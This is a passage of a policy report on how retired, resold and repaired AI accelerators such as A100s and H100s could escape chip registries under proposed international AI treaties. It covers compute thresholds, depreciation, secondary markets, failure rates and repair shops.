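# Retired and secondhand AI chips as an untracked source of computing power under an international AI agreement

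## Why old chips matter to an agreement that counts chips

AI companies train their models on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 or Google's TPUs. Data centers replace these chips every few years, and the old ones go to lighter work, resale, repair, or scrap. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI training by tracking accelerators, but none is in force. If states adopted one, inspectors would have to track old chips as well as new ones, because a retired chip can still do arithmetic. A state that gathered enough of them could run a covert program, meaning a secret AI training effort that breaks the agreement.

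### From one chip to a training cluster

An accelerator rarely works alone. The manufacturer packages the processor with stacks of fast memory and mounts the package on a module. In a common data-center version of the H100, eight modules share one board inside one server. Servers go into racks, and fast network links join the racks into a cluster. Some newer products come as a whole rack, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 processors into effectively one machine.

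Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers as the model processes an enormous amount of text. Developers split this work across many chips that must constantly exchange results, so the network connecting the chips matters nearly as much as the chips themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that large-scale training often takes thousands of specialized chips in one high-performance cluster, and gives this as one reason to govern AI through hardware. Chips are physical objects that can be counted and withheld, unlike algorithms, which can be copied freely.

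A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is its FLOP per second. Speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100, for example, works about twice as fast in the 8-bit format FP8 as in the 16-bit format FP16. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It adds up different chips in H100-equivalents, each set at 989 trillion FLOP per second in FP16. Nvidia rates the older A100 at 312 trillion in the same format, so an A100 counts for about 0.32 of an H100.

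Take a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Real clusters reach only part of their rated speed, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% in FP8, which for one H100 comes to roughly 989 trillion useful FLOP per second. Then:

10^24 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years on one chip.

A thousand H100s would finish in just under 12 days. The A100 has no FP8 hardware, but a thousand A100s running at 50% of their FP16 speed would finish in about 74 days. The total number of operations is the same in both cases, so a limit on that total applies equally to old and new chips.

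### What an agreement would count

The proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the agreement bans or monitors a training run or a group of chips. From outside the building, inspectors cannot see how much computing a run uses, but they can count chips, and the number of chips limits how much training anyone can do in a given time. The proposals therefore call for a chip registry, a record of each chip's identity, owner and location that is updated at every transfer. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would submit a register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, quantity and network connections of the state's chips, with serial numbers "where available".

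The proposals differ a great deal on where to draw the line. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which give a figure: the draft treaty; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), which aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years; and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023). The last column of the table extends the calculation above, again for H100s in FP8 at 50% of rated speed.

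| Proposal | Upper limit on training | Speed at which monitoring or licensing of chips starts | Time for 1,000 H100s to reach the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | above 16 H100-equivalents | 12 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | 117 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s in FP16) | 32 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s in FP16) | 32 years |

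The rows are not perfectly alike. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ban at 10^25 FLOP, but the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap also co-wrote, offers that number as an example of an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. Aguirre's cap covers all the computing that goes into a model's output, not just training. For scale, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the strictest proposal would already forbid repeating that training run. The EU AI Act also puts requirements on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), but it does not track chips.

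How much old chips matter depends largely on the limit a future agreement sets. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a thousand stray H100s are a serious problem because they could reach it within two weeks. At 10^27 they hardly matter, since a violator would need something like 100,000 of them for four months. But a high limit may need to be lowered over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given AI capability fall about threefold each year. At that pace, a limit of 10^27 would have to drop to 10^24 in a little over six years to keep covering the same capability. The draft treaty would restrict research partly to slow these efficiency gains.

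The 16-chip limit determines which used chips may stay outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues chose it because few individuals own that much hardware (16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025) and because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The limit applies to memory as well as speed, and a collection of old chips can reach the memory limit first. Fifty A100s stay under the speed limit, but 16 A100s of the 80-gigabyte version already hold the permitted 1,280 gigabytes, so a seventeenth would exceed the memory limit.

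### Why production is the easy end

Few companies can make AI accelerators, and Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors inside them, and Scher and colleagues think probably only two or three plants run the process used for most current models. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, which somewhat complicates oversight. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could follow each new chip from fabrication to installation, and that in the worst case states could halt production.

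After the first sale, inspectors would have to trace chips to cloud companies, universities, government laboratories and resellers. Physical detection helps only with large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite imagery can reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s, though they base that figure on a single open-source analysis. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. For sites between those sizes, inspectors would depend heavily on records.

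### One chip from factory to shredder

TSMC makes the H100's processor, a packaging line joins it to its memory, and testers sort the good units from the bad. A record that begins with finished products misses the rejects, some of which may have only a few faulty parts. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at fabrication, which would let inspectors check what entered the line against the good chips and scrap that came out.

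A server maker then installs the chip and sells the server to a cloud company. This stage produces plenty of paperwork, but it may identify only the server and its buyer, while the registry needs to know which chip is inside and where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly note that sales and company records can trace most of the world's existing chips to an owner but don't show which building they are in. An inspector who reads serial numbers at the rack would record both the chip and its location.

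After some years the owner moves the server to less demanding work, such as answering users' queries with finished models, perhaps at another site. A record built from sales doesn't show this change because nothing is sold. On paper, the draft treaty covers this case, since states would have to give its technical body 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, including domestic moves, and wait for approval.

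The owner then sells the chips, perhaps to a firm in IT asset disposition (ITAD), the business of removing, wiping, reselling or recycling retired computer equipment, or to a broker elsewhere in the secondary market, the trade in used accelerators and servers. Brokers can split and combine lots, and a listing that gives only model and quantity breaks the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held an item at each moment. Under the draft's articles, all chip transfers need approval, yet states need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and aggregation of small unmonitored groups of chips. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues considered registering every sale above one H100-equivalent but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips once states have cataloged the clusters. That may be right when the catalog is first completed, but every later round of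 retirements produces more loose chips, so inspectors would need to match the seller's list of serial numbers against the buyer's.

Repairs can also make chip records inaccurate. When a technician swaps modules, the server's outer serial number no longer matches the chips inside, and a chip that its owner wrote off as dead may work again. Scher and colleagues would treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. They also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to keep them from being repaired and used secretly. A log of serial numbers entering and leaving the workshop would expose most mismatches.

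Hardware that nobody wants to repair goes to a recycler, who may salvage parts first and may record only the total weight, although the registry requires a record of each chip. The draft forbids salvage without permission. Even when chips are shredded, the certificate of destruction is a weakness if its serial numbers come from the delivery note and no outsider watched the shredding. Verified destruction requires both making a chip permanently unusable and doing so in a way that an outside inspector can confirm.

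### Chips that predate the registry and chips that leave it

Millions of accelerators already in use would lack the record that the H100 in this example had from the time it was made. For chips sold before a registry exists, inspectors would have to reconstruct ownership from declarations, old invoices and searches. Scher and colleagues would ask manufacturers and distributors for sales records from the previous few years, which could miss the oldest chips. An A100 sold in 2020, for example, may have had several owners since. Small clusters would also be registered last. The treaty text gives states 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but Scher and colleagues' timetable has clusters of about 16 H100-equivalents registered only in the second year.

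Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and has little to do with their share of the world total. This seems correct for a threshold set in FLOP. A thousand missing H100s need 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP whether the rest of the world owns a million chips or a hundred million. If so, inspectors could not concentrate only on production, even if new chips soon far outnumber old ones.

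Chips that drop out of a working registry are a separate problem that gets less attention in the literature. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's work into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, steering new chips into those facilities, and finding existing chips outside them. They reason that if inspectors track all new chips successfully, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. This holds only if no chip later drops out of the registry. None of the three movements in their scheme goes from a monitored facility to an unmonitored one, which is the path a retired chip takes when the registry loses track of it. They assume the agreement would normally refuse transfers out of the monitored system, but a refusal stops only the transfers that are reported.

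The two groups also change differently over time. The stock of chips missed by the first search shrinks as they wear out. Later losses keep adding to the missing stock, and their size depends on the leakage rate, the share of retired chips that go missing from the registry each year. Suppose, for illustration, that owners retire a million H100s a year and the leakage rate is 1%, so ten thousand go missing annually. If those chips stayed scattered among thousands of buyers, they could not train a large model together. In one working cluster, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^27 in a little over three years.

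## What company accounts and market reports show about retirement and resale

The figure of a million H100s retired each year in the last example was an assumption. The real number is unknown because the companies that own most of the world's accelerators do not report how many they retire. They do report how many years they expect their servers to last, and most guesses about when old chips will reach the market start from those figures.

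### How long the owners expect servers to last

A company that buys a server spreads the expense over the server's useful life, the number of years it expects to use the machine. Each year's share is called depreciation. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of $1 billion of AI servers, for which depreciation is $167 million a year over six years or $200 million a year over five. The company spends the same cash either way, but the longer life raises its reported profit in the early years.

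The table below combines Sean's comparison of the latest annual reports with filing excerpts from Hudson Labs, a financial data firm, on Microsoft's and Meta's earlier changes.

| Company | Useful life of servers and network equipment | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Servers from 5 to 6 in January 2024; some equipment back to 5 in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | From 4 to 6 in July 2022 |
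| Alphabet (Google's parent) | generally 6 years | None stated in the 2025 report |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | From 4–5 in 2023 and 2024; most equipment to 5.5 in January 2025 |

Estimated useful lives of three or four years used to be common, and all four companies have since extended theirs, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In January 2025, though, Amazon shortened an estimate, citing the faster pace of AI development. The change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation, according to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its annual report. Meta lengthened its estimate the same month and expected the change to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

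None of these figures is specific to AI chips. As Sean points out, no filing has a separate line for them, so a six-year life covers web servers and network switches as well as H100s. Alphabet's report, as reproduced by edgar.tools (2026), gives only a combined share for servers and network equipment, about 60% of its technical infrastructure. Microsoft's extension from 15 years to 25, which took effect in July 2026, applies to data center buildings and offices, not to servers, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*.

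### Why an accounting life is not a retirement date

Cooper explains that under both US and international accounting rules, useful life is the period over which a particular company expects to use an asset, not a physical property of the hardware. Two owners of identical chips can properly choose three years and six years if they have different replacement plans. Revising the estimate also doesn't move any hardware, and Meta's servers stayed in their racks when the company raised their useful life to 5.5 years.

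Companies can retire chips before their accounting life ends. When Amazon shortened its estimate of equipment life, it also recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it had decided to retire early, according to Cooper. The charges show that early retirement happens on a large scale, but not how many machines were involved or whether they held accelerators.

Chips can also stay in use much longer. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, depreciates its equipment over six years. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that in August 2026 CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the chip. CoreWeave may have bought those chips well after 2020, so they could be less than nine years old when the contract ends.

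Company accounts give an inspector the least information about the oldest chips. Suppose a company buys an accelerator for $30,000 and depreciates it evenly over six years, assuming no resale value. If the chip disappears after four years, $10,000 of its cost is still on the books, and the company has to record a loss that an auditor may ask about. If it disappears after seven years, its book value is already zero, so the company has no loss to record and only a physical count would reveal that the chip is missing.

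Useful lives still give a rough idea of when chips will be retired. For chips installed between 2022 and 2024, a three-year life puts retirement between 2025 and 2027, and a six-year life between 2028 and 2030. Forecasts from the recycling trade cover much the same years. In March 2026 Linda Li, an executive at the Hong Kong ITAD group Li-Tong, told the trade journal Resource Recycling that the first real wave of AI servers would probably come out between 2026 and 2029, in staggered batches. In June the analyst David Daoud, writing in the same journal, expected large numbers around 2029 to 2031. Neither forecast rests on a published count. If Daoud's forecast is closer, the parties to an agreement signed soon would have a few years to record serial numbers before most of these chips are retired.

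### The dispute over how fast old chips lose their value

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the big technology companies in November 2025 of overstating the useful lives of their equipment to inflate reported profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia answers that older chips stay in use, moving from the largest training runs to inference (answering users' queries) and later to general scientific computing.

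Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 note by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, tests that answer. Kshirsagar reasons that resale can justify five- or six-year lives only if there are enough buyers, new chips do not overwhelm demand, and rental prices hold up. He thinks all three conditions fail. Nvidia's data center revenue exceeded $115 billion a year, while the market for older chips was a fraction of that size. New generations arrive every 12 to 18 months and lower the price of the previous one. H100 rents had fallen from a peak of more than $8 an hour to $2.10, and A100s rented for $1.35. A buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling and networking, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies that would be selling.

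The research firm Alpine Macro took the other side that month, according to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025). Its analysts argued that better software had made the A100 two to three times faster than at launch, that inference rarely needs the newest hardware, and that Chinese demand would absorb a good deal of supply. They added that Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had made a similar claim about six-year-old A100s. Mike Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, said that when the contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately found a customer for them at 95% of the original price.

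That 95% is compatible with the fall in rents that Kshirsagar describes, provided that CoreWeave signed the original contract well below the $8 peak. Kshirsagar also argues that an old chip becomes worthless once its power and cooling cost more than its work is worth, and that rents had already fallen to operating costs plus a small margin. But an H100 draws roughly one kilowatt including cooling, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 10 cents an hour, or 5% of the $2.10 rent. Staff, space and repairs add to that, but an owner would not switch the chip off because of the power bill alone.

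His better argument is that power is scarce. If a site cannot get more electricity, its owner can earn more by using the power it has for newer, more efficient chips. This works only if the site can support them. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling, and Tom's Hardware gives legacy infrastructure as one reason the A100 still makes money. In an older data hall, the owner's only alternative to keeping old chips may be to leave the racks empty.

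### What happened to rents, use and prices in 2026

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the operators' view of how long chips stay busy. In August Intrator told investors that "pricing for prior generation SKUs is at or above where it was years ago" (an SKU is a product model). He sells older capacity and did not publish the rates, so his statement alone is weak evidence. The A100 contract into 2029 is better evidence, because a customer has committed money to it. Newer chips became scarce as well. MPAK (2026) reported in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin*, on the Russian hardware site iXBT, that Nvidia's B200 was selling in September for more than at its launch a year earlier and that older cards were still in strong demand.

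Evidence on utilization is weaker. Neither Kress nor Alpine Macro gave figures by chip model, and "full utilization" can mean either that customers have rented every chip or that the chips are computing most of the time. The difference would matter to inspectors because a chip that is rented but idle has spare capacity.

Resale prices are even harder to pin down. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by a hardware dealer, put a used A100 at $2,800 to $4,500 in April. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of an online marketplace, shows $9,490 for the 80-gigabyte version. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes an October listing of 9,600 used A100s for about $60 million, or roughly $6,250 each with their servers included. Memory size, condition and packaging explain some of the spread.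 All of these figures come from sellers, and Stoa labels the levels in its quote tool as illustrative.

The spread affects any guess about what a covert program would buy. An A100 has about 0.32 of an H100's speed in FP16, so the dealer's price works out to $9,000 to $14,000 per H100-equivalent, and Stoa's to about $30,000. Stoa's price for an H100 is $25,860. Used A100s are therefore a cheaper source of computing than H100s at the dealer's price, but a more expensive one at Stoa's. H100s were also cheaper to rent in December 2025, when A100s cost about twice as much for the same amount of FP16 computing.

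*Server resale values surge in AI-driven markets* (Daoud, 2026) summarizes an ITAD company's report that used servers sold in 2025 for about 2.5 times their seven-year average. These were mainly general business servers, and prices rose because ordinary memory modules were in short supply. AI servers also contain ordinary memory, so when memory is expensive, a dismantler has more reason to take them apart. Their accelerators may then go to a different buyer from the rest of the machine.

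Much of the dispute is about money, but inspectors need to know whether chips still work. Rajgopal observes that a chip can be economically obsolete while it is still running. If the critics are right, more chips will leave data centers early and sell cheaply. If the operators are right, fewer will leave for now, but those that do will be valuable enough to repair and resell, so fewer will be shredded. An agreement would have to cope with either outcome.

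### How many chips change hands

Dealers publish asking prices but almost never the number of chips they sell. A listing may find no buyer, and several brokers can advertise the same lot. Standard Mobile Company reports "record volumes" and estimates that AI upgrades in 2025 and 2026 displaced $4.2 billion worth of business accelerators. That could mean 1.5 million A100s at the dealer's lowest price or about 160,000 H100s at Stoa's price. Some of the displaced chips may still be working for the same owner. The dealer also says the time between upgrades has shrunk from five years to under three, which fits badly with the useful lives in the table and with CoreWeave's contracts.

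The ITAD survey that Daoud describes is based on a count of more than 2.5 million items processed between 2019 and 2025, and it found no sustained increase in the volume of retired equipment in 2025. But the 56 organizations that answered its questions are ordinary employers whose equipment includes many laptops. The survey could easily miss a large number of accelerators retired by a few cloud companies.

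Rajgopal tried to count chips from the owner's side by estimating Meta's chip fleet from public statements. He chose Meta partly because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have. He wants companies to publish a fleet table that investors could audit, and inspectors could use the same table. If it listed opening stock, purchases, retirements and closing stock for each chip model, inspectors would have a reason to visit any company whose figures did not add up.

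### Where the chips go and what papers go with them

Companies often reuse a retired chip internally before it changes owners, for example by moving it from training to inference. The other routes take the chip out of the company. The table lists the usual trade documents for each route and the main thing a registry would still have to obtain.

| Route | Papers that normally go with the hardware | What a registry would still need |
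|---|---|---|
| Reuse by the same owner | Internal asset record | Notice of the new site |
| Direct sale to a smaller cloud company | Contract, invoice and packing list; customs papers for an export | Serial numbers of chips as well as servers |
| Sale through a broker | Quote, purchase order and invoice, often by model and quantity | The earlier and later owners of each chip |
| Sale through an exchange | Buyer's request, supplier's offer, shipping record | A check of serial numbers on delivery |
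| Handover to an ITAD firm | Pickup list, receiving report, data-wiping certificates | A separate entry for each accelerator |
| Delivery to a recycler | Weight record, certificate of recycling | A record of each chip and an outside witness |

Smaller cloud companies are natural buyers of used chips because they already have power and cooling. Many deals go through brokers, and Stoa says that buyers and sellers still rely on private quotes, stale lists and partial information from brokers. Stoa sells a remedy for this, so it has an interest in describing the trade this way, but the wide range of A100 prices suggests that the description is fair. Used chips also cross borders. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price in China.

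A more organized market opened on July 17, 2026, when Compute Exchange, which already ran a marketplace for rented computing, began matching buyers and sellers of used accelerators, chiefly H100s and A100s. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), the platform finds a qualified supplier for each buyer's request, then helps with sourcing, shipping and the transaction. The company says requests have ranged from hundreds of chips to tens of thousands. A request may not lead to a sale, and a buyer can send the same one to several sellers, but the largest requests are big enough to matter under any of the stricter thresholds.

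Compute Exchange, a marketplace for used chips, could make an inspector's work easier because it deals with both sides of a trade and could collect serial numbers from each. Its figures need some care, however, because its chief executive, Carmen Li, also founded Silicon Data, which publishes price benchmarks for computing and whose rental index Kshirsagar used.

IT asset disposition (ITAD) firms take equipment from owners who would rather not find a buyer themselves. Re-Teck, the ITAD arm of Li-Tong, handles more than 100 million devices a year. Linda Li told Resource Recycling that shredding is a last resort. Workers first take equipment apart, test and grade it, and harvest the parts worth selling. Cameras with recognition software can identify a device's model, configuration and cosmetic grade within seconds, which speeds up sorting, but they do not distinguish one H100 from another.

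The trade routinely keeps records, but it developed this habit to protect data. In the survey that Daoud summarizes, 52% of organizations cited NIST 800-88, a US government standard for erasing storage media. Owners worry about drives because they hold customer files. An accelerator's fast memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so data protection gives owners little reason to log each accelerator. They may now have other reasons to do so. Li says that owners increasingly ask for tracking by serial number, along with compliance papers and carbon reports, although she adds that combining data from facilities around the world is complex.

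### Chips that their designers keep

A large share of accelerators never enters these markets. Google designs its TPUs and has run most of them in its own data centers, and Amazon does the same with its Trainium chips. Amazon reported with its first-quarter 2026 results that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, over half of them Trainium. If they last five or six years, more than a million Trainium chips from that year would retire around 2031 or 2032. Rajgopal describes Meta as a company that never sells its chips.

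When a company designs, owns and operates its own chips, as Google does with its TPUs, there are no invoices or resale prices to trace and no second owner to question. The chips have few outside buyers, so the company can keep them running, strip them for parts or send them to a recycler, and its own database may be the only record of which it did. The best outside check is the number of chips that TSMC and the packaging companies delivered. Inspectors could compare that number with the chips they find on site and those that an outsider saw destroyed. A missing TPU would be less useful to most buyers than a missing H100, because it depends on Google's own boards, network and software.

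Amazon may soon start selling its Trainium AI chips, which it has so far kept in its own buildings. On the company's October 2026 earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy said that customers kept asking for Trainium outside Amazon's cloud and that the company intended to offer it by the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). He also said that Amazon was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds, which comes to some 2.25 million a year. Outside customers who own Trainium chips could then resell them, including through brokers. Recording each chip's serial number before it leaves Amazon would be far easier than tracing the chip afterwards.

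## What reliability data show about the useful life of a used chip

How much computing a used chip can still do depends on how often accelerators fail, whether workshops can repair them, and how well an older design runs current training methods. Book value and resale price do not measure this. Operators of large clusters have published several failure records, but most cover interruptions to training, and only a few report how many chips failed permanently.

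### What Meta's training runs counted

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days while Meta was training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. The chips ran in sync, so one failure could stop them all and send the job back to its last saved state. Meta had planned 47 of the interruptions. Of the 419 unexpected ones, Meta attributed about 78%, or roughly 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

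Accelerators probably caused 268 of the 419 stops, or 64%, although the paper's text gives 58.7%. The paper's table lists 148 stops for faulty GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator Nvidia makes), 72 for their high-bandwidth memory, 19 for memory inside the processor, 17 for a control processor, 6 for silent data corruption and 6 for thermal parts. The counts for all causes add up to exactly 419, but the percentages add up to only about 95%. The table prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 is 35.3% of 419, and correcting that figure brings the total to about 100%.

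A yearly rate follows if every one of those stops killed a different chip:

268 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.64% in 54 days, and 1.64% × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 11% a year.

A December 2025 SpaceDaily report put the Llama study's annual failure rate at 9%. That figure probably comes from the study's two largest categories of GPU fault, whose 220 stops work out to 9.1% a year. The report also mentions critics who say AI chips realistically last two or three years. At a 9% failure rate, half the chips would still work after seven years, so the critics' case has to rest on economics.

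Meta's later runs were interrupted less often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU computing fell from the most common cause of interruptions to the fourth, at 7.4%, while high-bandwidth memory rose to first, at 22.9%. Meta attributes the improvement to its work on specific faults and its "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Some of the isolated chips presumably still work to some extent, so an inspector would want to know where they go.

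### Why an interruption is not a dead chip

Many faults stop a program but leave the chip usable. A memory error, for example, can end the process using the bad memory, after which the same chip can run a new process. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, call such cases hardware-operable failures, meaning that training can resume on the same machines without a reset, repair or replacement. They cite a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which a restart on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In another study, of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures. These figures differ too much for either to be a reliable basis for estimating the number of dead chips from Meta's interruptions.

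Replacement counts are better evidence. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois system with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. Their error logs cover 895 days for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s. A draft of the same study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, reports 14,821 critical errors on the A100s, each of a type that can kill a job or require an engineer to step in. In the same period, the operators replaced four A100s, about one for every 3,700 errors. The H100s had 1,821 errors and two replacements.

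That is a replacement rate of about 0.4% a year for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements, so a standard 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's chips also ran under fairly mild conditions. Liquid cooling kept their average temperature at or below 40°C, and average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The H100s came in a package with Nvidia's own central processor, which may make them more reliable than the common version.

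Amazon's experience also supports this. Goedecke, a blogger, notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. This is weaker evidence of chip life than it sounds, because technicians can replace the chips inside a server and keep it in service. Goedecke also found an anonymous comment about an academic cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, which would be under 4% a year.

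### How chips aged in the Titan supercomputer

Delta's record covers two and a half years at most, and many used chips will be older than that. The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. Titan held 18,688 GPUs at a time, and the laboratory had to rework them three times, twice for mechanical assembly and once for the circuit boards.

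*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 had a memory error that the hardware could not correct and 1,127 lost their connection to the host computer. The other 15,099 had not failed when their records ended. Dividing the 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives a failure rate of about 4% a year. The rate for these pre-2016 GPUs must have been somewhat higher, because the 100,000 GPU-years include newer GPUs that hardly failed.

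Many of the failures came after about three and a half years. If the laboratory had sold its GPUs after three years, the buyers would have had most of the problems. Both types of failure were typical signs of bad resistors on the circuit board, a fairly specific cause, so the 4% figure does not apply directly to H100s. A similar batch defect could still disable a large part of a hidden stock within a year or two.

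Heat also affected reliability. Ostrouchov and colleagues found that reliability varied with the details of the cooling system, and a reanalysis in *SSH-Net* (2026) shows that GPUs in the top cage of a cabinet survived less often than those in the bottom cage. Two used chips of the same age can therefore have quite different remaining lives.

Engineers often describe a machine's failure rate over its life with a "bathtub" curve, which is high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the end. A used chip has already survived the early period of high failure rates, but it may be closer to the late one. Used lots may also contain a disproportionate share of bad chips, since owners have reason to get rid of those first. According to *AIReSim* (2026), a small proportion of servers causes most of the recurring failures that have a systematic cause. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions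 from numerical errors to seven machines.

Some of those errors were silent data corruption, in which a chip keeps running but gives wrong results. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) explains that heavy training can expose defects that would pass a factory's stress tests, so a buyer's quick test could miss them too. Meta's engineers needed between several hours and several days to find the cause of each error. A covert program with used chips would need people who can do this work.

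### Which faults a workshop can repair

In the Delta study, operators gave up on the four A100s because they would no longer start, and on the two H100s because they had uncorrectable memory errors and had failed at row remapping, a process in which the chip replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare one. An A100 or H100 can do this up to 512 times, but the spares for a particular section of memory can run out sooner. Even then, the chip can often shut off the bad area and keep running. Together, the two mechanisms limited the effects of 92% of uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's H100s. Some chips that a careful operator discards would therefore still be useful to a less demanding owner.

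Workshops can repair many faults that occur outside the processor. The best account of this trade is *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg in July 2025. It found about a dozen small companies in China that repaired advanced Nvidia chips, mainly H100s and A100s that the United States had barred from export there. One Shenzhen company had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it began repairing AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers. A second Shenzhen company, which used to rent out GPUs, could repair up to 200 a month.

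The first company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per chip ($1,400 to $2,800), and the second about 10% of the original price. Their work included testing software, repairing fans, diagnosing and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. People in the industry said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. Nvidia cannot legally service restricted chips in China. A spokesperson called using them without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the number of customers paying for repairs is evidence against this.

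At full capacity, the two companies would repair 8,400 chips a year. The report gives no figures for the other ten or so companies and no success rate for any of them. If each chip needs repair every two to five years, 8,400 repairs a year would correspond to 17,000 to 42,000 chips in use. At the 11% annual rate from the Llama 3 run, they would correspond to about 76,000. Inspectors can use repair volume to detect a hidden stock, but not to estimate its size accurately.

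Prices affect which chips get repaired. Used H100s were listed at around $26,000 in 2026, so a repair costs at most about a tenth of the chip's value. For an A100 at the dealer's price of $2,800 to $4,500, a repair could cost from a third of the chip's value to all of it. Commercial owners will therefore repair most H100s but strip many A100s for parts. A state that could not buy replacements would have reason to repair both.

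### What limits an old chip in training

A chip that works perfectly is still limited by its design. The table combines the speeds given earlier with specifications from the circuit-board maker NextPCB, TRG Datacenters' *NVIDIA GPUs H100 vs. A100*, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*. The last row shows power divided by rated speed.

| | A100 (80 GB) | H100 |
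|---|---|---|
| Speed in FP16 (trillion FLOP per second) | 312 | 989 |
| Speed in FP8 (trillion FLOP per second) | no FP8 hardware | about 1,980 |
| Memory | 80 GB at 2 TB per second | 80 GB at 3.35 TB per second |
| Links to other GPUs in the server | 600 GB per second | 900 GB per second |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W |
| Energy per trillion FLOP | 1.28 joules (FP16) | 0.71 joules (FP16), 0.35 (FP8) |

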